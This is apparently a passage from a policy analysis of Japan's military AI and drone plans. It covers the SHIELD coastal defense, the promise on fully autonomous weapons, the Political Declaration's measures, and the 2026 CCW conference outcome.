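The drone purchases are further along than the Defense AI Vision. Japan's Ministry of Defense set aside ¥100.1 billion for unmanned systems in fiscal 2026. During fiscal 2027, which ends in March 2028, it intends to build SHIELD (Synchronized, Hybrid, Integrated and Enhanced Littoral Defense), a layered coastal defense that uses unmanned systems.

The ministry's drone plans are modeled largely on Ukraine's experience. The ministry notes that Ukrainian forces have destroyed expensive Russian ships and bombers with cheap, expendable unmanned craft. In *Direction of Defense Capability Transformation (2)* (2026), it lists intelligence, targeting, attack and combat support as uses for its own unmanned systems, and says it is testing, developing and acquiring them at the same time.

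In its budget request for fiscal 2027, Japan's Ministry of Defense lists nine priorities, with AI and unmanned systems at the top. The request includes the attack drones and the target-selection system based on existing foreign technology. It also assigns unmanned systems a role in counterstrikes, meaning strikes on an attacker's territory. The ministry asks for about ¥9 trillion in spending on projects under the current buildup program. Projects that depend on the revised security documents have no price yet because the ministry will settle them while the government compiles the budget, so the request does not show the full cost of the drone plans.

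Press reports of a draft for fiscal 2027 to 2031 put the number of unmanned systems at about 52,000, or more than 10,000 a year. The government has not adopted a new buildup program, however, and budget limits could reduce the number. The ministry had estimated that it needed ¥70–80 trillion for defense over the five years, compared with about ¥43 trillion in the current program. According to Kojima, Kyodo reported in late November that the government was moving towards just under ¥60 trillion. On 1 December the two ruling parties agreed that this was too little, according to another Kyodo report relayed by China News Service (2026).

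The promised supervision would be difficult to maintain even with a much smaller fleet. The SDF wants more machines because it will have fewer people, so each person will have to supervise more machines. The Vision's principles do not limit how many drones one operator may control.

### Which rules cover equipment that Japan buys

SHIELD will use both drones that Japan develops and drones that it buys. The 2025 Guideline's reviews cover an attack drone that ATLA develops with machine learning, but probably not a finished foreign drone with similar software, even though both could guard the same beach and make the same mistake.

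The Vision is broader than the ministry's 2025 Guideline. Its principles run from research to operation, so they also apply to a purchased drone once the SDF uses it. Troops would need training against automation bias, and someone would have to monitor the software and check its updates. The ministry also says it will ensure that AI-equipped defense equipment is lawful on the basis of the "relevant rules". However, the detailed rules it has published are in the Guideline, which it wrote for research and development, and this leaves a gap for finished foreign products.

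International law partly fills this gap. Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which Japan joined in 2004, requires a state that develops or buys a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use. But it does not specify who conducts the review or how, and it does not require the state to publish the result or to answer the guideline's technical questions, such as whether the operator can intervene in time.

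The ministry also has less to examine when it buys a finished drone from abroad. A Japanese development team can hand over its training data and change a design that gives the operator too little time, whereas a foreign manufacturer may refuse to disclose its data and may already have thousands of identical drones in production. The ministry could make the guideline's questions a condition of purchase and test samples among fishing boats on Japanese coasts. The Vision's advice on contracts would support that, but it concentrates on continuity of supply and the freedom to change vendors. There is little time to introduce new procedures, since the ministry wants SHIELD in place by March 2028 and has yet to publish its implementation plan.

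### The objection from Japan's exclusively defensive policy

Some opponents object to the weapons whether or not the AI works well. Under its "exclusively defense-oriented policy", Japan uses force only after an armed attack and limits both that force and its military capabilities to the minimum needed for self-defense. Shimbun Akahata (2026), the Japanese Communist Party's newspaper, calls counterstrike capability unconstitutional. It reports that the government told ruling-party lawmakers on 11 November that Japan had only just begun to build this capability and needed more and better weapons for it. The newspaper links this buildup to the government's push for warfare that uses AI. Taku Yamazoe, the party's policy chief, said the revised documents would put the military first in every area of society, according to the state broadcaster China National Radio (2026).

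The government responds that the ability to strike back does not make Japan an aggressor. Its 2022 National Security Strategy described counterstrike as a minimum measure of self-defense and ruled out striking first. Koizumi said in October 2026 that Japan would not start an attack but must be able to stop threats against it.

The Communist Party objects to the capability itself, and the Vision's rules on human control do not answer that objection, because a drone that can hit a base in another country can do so however closely an officer supervises it. The government's answer is its long-held position that Japan may respond once an enemy has begun an attack, even before the first missile lands. Applying that position requires someone to decide, for example, whether trucks in a satellite picture are preparing to launch missiles or taking part in an exercise. The ministry reserves that decision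 for people, but AI makes the position more dependent on their good judgment, because they would decide quickly, from material that AI had sorted. A mistake could turn a counterstrike into a first strike. Drones that can only defend Japan's own coast are much easier to reconcile with the policy.

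## Japan's promise on fully autonomous weapons compared with international rules

Japan's promise not to build fully autonomous weapons is older than the ministry's AI policies. In March 2019 Nobushige Takamizawa, then Japan's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament, told government experts in Geneva that Japan had not developed such weapons and had no plans to do so. He also spoke of the "positive effects" of autonomous weapons under human oversight, according to an AP report, *In 'Killer Robots' debate, Japan shuns fully automated arms* (2019).

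Japan explained its position at length in the Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Working paper submitted by Japan to the United Nations on emerging technologies* (2024). It submitted the paper on 24 May 2024, after the UN General Assembly had asked all members for their views on lethal autonomous weapons systems. The defense ministry later based the requirements in its 2025 Guideline on this paper.

### What Japan promised and what it did not

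Japan is firmest about weapons that are already unlawful, which it says it "will not" research, develop or operate. For "autonomous weapon systems with lethal force that operate completely without human involvement", it says only that it "does not intend to develop" them. This wording leaves Japan room to change its position and does not mention buying such weapons. However, Japan also argues that international rules must not permit any state to develop or use them, so it could hardly buy one without contradicting itself.

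The promise covers only some lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). Japan describes LAWS as weapons that, once activated, find and attack targets with lethal force without further action by an operator. This description comes from draft articles that it proposed in March 2023 with Australia, Britain, Canada, South Korea and the United States. Japan wants to ban only LAWS that nobody can use lawfully and those that operate completely without human involvement. For the rest, it favors limits on the types of target and on the duration, area and scale of operation, for instance through self-destruct or self-deactivation mechanisms. Arab News (2024) reported that Japan had no intention of developing LAWS, which makes the promise sound much broader than it is.

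Suppose an officer launches a drone over a strait with orders to attack landing craft within an area of ten square kilometers for two hours. The drone finds a landing craft and sinks it without contacting anyone. The drone is an autonomous weapon under Japan's description. But the officer chose the area, the time and the type of target, so it is hard to argue that the drone operated *completely* without human involvement. Read literally, that phrase excludes very little that an armed force would want, because somebody nearly always launches a weapon for a purpose.

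The "appropriate level of human judgment" is the more demanding part of Japan's position, but the working paper's wording could weaken it. In the paper, Japan seeks to ban fully autonomous weapons that both lack an appropriate level of human judgment and cannot operate within a responsible chain of human command. A government could argue that a drone escapes the ban because it has a commander, even if that commander exercised too little judgment. The defense ministry's checklist for A-2 is stricter because it requires both human judgment and a responsible chain of command, so a project with a clear chain of command but too little human judgment should fail.

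Japan sets no minimum for how much human judgment is appropriate. It argues that what counts as meaningful human involvement may vary with a weapon's characteristics, performance and operational status, and with future technology. There is a case for this flexibility, since a weapon operating for two hours over empty sea puts fewer civilians at risk than one operating for two hours over a fishing ground. The working paper does contain one usable test, which is that commanders and operators must know enough about the weapon to make it do what they intend. For example, an officer who cannot predict which boats the software will misidentify as landing craft would fail this test.

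Japan also does not specify when human judgment must be exercised, or whether anyone must check again before the attack. An officer's decision at launch may be sound, but a ferry could enter the area an hour later. Japan wants limits on target types but does not name any class of military target that autonomous weapons should not attack. A drone that targets individual soldiers could in principle meet the same conditions as one that targets ships.

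Japan warns against bans based only on the degree of autonomy, because autonomy is a spectrum and the technology keeps changing. Yet its own promise concerns weapons "completely without human involvement", which are at one end of that spectrum. The promise is therefore easy to support but offers little help with weapons that involve humans to some degree.

The promise does not cover software that recommends targets to a person. Japan wants states to keep their talks on LAWS separate from those on responsible military AI, since AI has lawful uses in decision support and many other fields. That is reasonable, but the promise therefore does not apply to a commander who approves every target the software suggests, however little time the commander spends on each.

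### Japan's case for keeping people involved

Japan accepts that international humanitarian law (IHL) does not explicitly mention human involvement, but argues that the lawful use of autonomous weapons requires it, partly because of how the weapons perform and partly because of accountability.

Japan writes that, "at least in the present moment", fully autonomous lethal weapons cannot necessarily ensure compliance with international humanitarian law (IHL). Without human involvement, a system may not work as its users intend, and civilians may die. Japan also points out that IHL binds the parties to a conflict, not their machines. If no human takes part in an attack, it may be difficult to identify the commander or operator responsible.

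Better software could defeat the argument from performance. If tests showed that a drone distinguished landing craft from ferries more reliably than sailors do, Japan could no longer say that the technology was not ready. The argument from accountability would still apply, because a machine can't stand trial, however accurate it is.

Neither argument is a moral objection to machines killing people. The UN Secretary-General does make that objection, calling the autonomous targeting of humans "a moral line that must not be crossed" in a passage that the campaign group Stop Killer Robots quotes. Someone who agrees with him would oppose even a weapon that never made a mistake, while Japan's reasoning could allow such a weapon if a person is responsible for it.

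Japan also thinks that weapons with some autonomous functions and proper human involvement can reduce human error, improve compliance with IHL and save labor. Saving labor is attractive to a force that is short of people. The claim about errors is more doubtful, and the working paper offers no data for it. Software doesn't get tired as a gunner does, but a faulty model repeats the same mistake on every drone that carries it. Which effect is larger depends on the weapon, so the claim supports testing these weapons more than it supports fielding them.

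The paper also deals with blame when a commander uses a lawful weapon for an unlawful attack. Japan wants to treat the illegality of the attack separately from the legality of the weapon. This works well for a rifle but less well for an autonomous drone, because an attack on the wrong boat may come from the officer's instructions, the software or both, and investigators would need good records to tell which.

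### A-2 is current policy

Requirement A-2 applies the promise to research projects. It reflects what Japan's Ministry of Defense calls Japan's "current policy stance" and is not a statute, so the ministry can rewrite it without a parliamentary vote. The provision for revising it after international talks does not specify whether it should become stricter or weaker. A strong international ban could lead the ministry to tighten A-2, but the ministry could also use the provision to justify loosening it if Japan's allies came to accept fully autonomous weapons.

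Japan has repeated the promise since 2019 through several changes of prime minister, most recently in the Defense AI Vision. A future government could still drop it by editing a guideline. A law or treaty would make that much harder, because the government would have to persuade parliament or publicly withdraw from the treaty.

### The ten measures of the Political Declaration

The US-led Political Declaration is broader than Japan's promise. It covers military AI in general, including software that never controls a weapon, throughout a system's life. It is not legally binding. The defense ministry counted 58 endorsing states in December 2024.

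The 2025 Guideline ends with development, so part of each measure falls outside it:

| Measure in the declaration | Closest part of the 2025 Guideline | What remains after development |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt principles for responsible AI | The guideline as a whole | Applying them to deployment and use |
| Ensure lawful use, and consider how AI could protect civilians | A-1 and B-7 | Lawfulness of each actual use |
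| Have senior officials oversee high-consequence systems | Both reviews | Oversight of deployment |
| Minimize unintended bias | B-3 | Bias that appears with new data |
| Ensure that personnel take appropriate care | B-1 | Care by the units in the field |
| Make methods, data and documents auditable | B-4 | Records of later changes |
| Train those who use AI or approve its use | B-2, through the design | The training itself |
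| Give each system explicit, well-defined uses | Review of the concept, and B-1 | Keeping units to those uses |
| Test over the whole life, and monitor systems that keep learning | B-5 | Tests after updates, and monitoring in service |
| Add safeguards against failure, such as a way to deactivate the system | B-6, with B-1 | Noticing and stopping a failure in the field |

The guideline is strongest on bias and auditability, which engineers can largely address before a weapon leaves the laboratory. It is weakest on training, because designers can make a drone's limits clear on the screen, but someone else has to teach the operators who join the SDF years later. The Defense AI Vision now promises both training and monitoring in service, so the ministry mainly still needs detailed procedures for them.

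Even for the development stage, the guideline omits some of the declaration's measures. The declaration calls for senior officials to oversee the most consequential systems, but the guideline does not specify the reviewers' rank. The guideline's review questions also leave out how AI might improve the protection of civilians, which states should consider under the declaration. A reviewer could approve a targeting system as lawful without asking whether its cameras could also warn the crew about a nearby school.

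The ministry notes that Britain and France, like Japan, oppose developing fully autonomous lethal weapons. But some allied rules cover more of a weapon's life than Japan's do. The US directive on autonomy in weapons, DoD Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023, covers acquisition and use as well as development. Unless an exception applies, senior officials must review an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. Britain's JSP 936, a defence ministry directive of November 2024, likewise sets requirements for AI throughout its life. Neither document specifies how much human control is enough, and the American standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment" is as open to interpretation as Japan's. Still, a drone bought from a foreign manufacturer is less likely to fall outside these directives than outside Japan's guideline.

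The declaration has no means of enforcement, so its influence depends on what the endorsing states do, above all the United States. The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy emphasizes speed, which makes Washington less likely to press other states to follow the declaration's measures.

Japan also supports REAIM, a series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain that the Netherlands and South Korea started. Japan endorsed an outcome document that calls for responsible use in line with international law. In June 2024, Japan's delegation to the Conference on Disarmament reaffirmed the country's commitment to REAIM, the Political Declaration and the UN-backed talks on LAWS (*Statement by Deputy Permanent Representative Umetsu*, 2024).

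### Proposals for binding rules

States have discussed lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS) since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 members. Members can add protocols on particular kinds of weapon, and each protocol binds only the states that join it.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes IHL, wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons that target people or behave unpredictably, and restricts the rest. The ban on targeting people goes well beyond Japan's promise. It would prohibit a drone that finds and attacks soldiers on a beach, even if an officer had chosen the beach, the hour and the enemy unit. A drone that attacks landing craft would probably remain lawful under restrictions. The difference is smaller for unpredictable weapons, since Japan regards predictability as a precondition for appropriate human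 judgment.

Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counts 130 states that favor a binding instrument on autonomous weapons and 76 that were ready to negotiate from a text by the CCW's expert group. The Arms Control Association's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls* lists Japan among the states that opposed a treaty or had not decided. In its working paper, Japan wrote that the talks should produce "not legal bindingness, but rather effective rules", such as codes of conduct, guidelines and good practices.

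The debate over autonomous weapons is more than a simple choice for or against negotiating a treaty, according to SIPRI (2025), a peace research institute in Stockholm. Japan, for example, wants no state to have fully autonomous lethal weapons, which is in substance a ban, but it does not insist that the ban be law.

Japan's main argument is that rules work only if the states with advanced technology take part. A protocol without China, Russia and the United States would bind Japan but not its neighbors. This is a serious concern for Japan, whose pilots already encounter Chinese drones over the East China Sea. But a protocol that banned only fully autonomous lethal weapons would place almost no new limits on Japan, which has already said it will not develop them. A treaty would restrict Japan more if it included wider bans, such as the ICRC's proposed ban on targeting people, or strict limits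 on how long and how far a drone may search for targets.

Japan prefers consensus because it keeps the major powers in the negotiations, but consensus also lets any one of them block a rule that Japan wants.

### UN votes and the November 2026 conference

Japan voted for the UN General Assembly's resolution on lethal autonomous weapons systems in December 2023, according to Yeni Şafak (2024), which cites Kyodo. On 29 October 2026, the Assembly's disarmament committee voted 163 to 5, with 9 abstentions, to call on members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons to move to negotiations. The United States, Japan's ally, voted against, as did Russia, North Korea, Israel and Belarus, while China abstained. Japan did not vote against the text, but Nihon Jiji Shimbun does not report whether it voted in favor.

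The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Seven states, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed 25 days of negotiations in 2027 to produce a draft protocol that year. The United States wanted a non-binding document, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that states could put such a document into effect immediately and revise it as technology changed.

Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the final text became weaker. A majority had backed a binding protocol by 2028. On the last night of talks, "protocol" became "instrument". At about two in the morning, the draft still had states negotiating an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate". By half past three, the draft said only that states would "elaborate" an instrument,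 and it no longer mentioned prohibitions and restrictions. Løvold's newsletter favors a treaty, but it is undisputed that the conference did not agree to open treaty negotiations. CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) also calls the result watered down and attributes this to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States, Russia and Israel.

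The expert group will now draft the instrument by consensus and report in 2028, recommending whether it should be a binding protocol. Løvold calls the process non-committal and thinks supporters of a treaty will have to pursue one elsewhere. Nihon Jiji Shimbun calls the drafting task a step forward because the group previously had only to collect elements for an instrument. Both views are defensible, but the same states will have the same veto in 2028, so a binding protocol looks unlikely unless Russia or the United States changes its position.

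The elements the conference approved are still fairly close to what Japan asked for in 2024. They provide that states should keep LAWS under responsible human command, limit their targets, duration and area, and be able to stop them where feasible. The text also excludes a weapon from the category of LAWS if the person planning or carrying out the attack decides on the specific target and the timing, a distinction that Japan's promise lacks. The drone in the strait is a LAWS by that test, because the officer chose a type of target and left the drone to find one.

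According to the International Committee of the Red Cross, the experts could not agree on the content of any prohibitions or restrictions and did little more than confirm general principles of international humanitarian law. As a result, no treaty yet supports Japan's belief that no state should have fully autonomous lethal weapons. Nihon Jiji Shimbun considers it reasonable for Japan to prefer rules that include the major powers. But before the experts meet again on 1 March 2027, it wants the government to explain whether it still holds that position and which rules it will propose.
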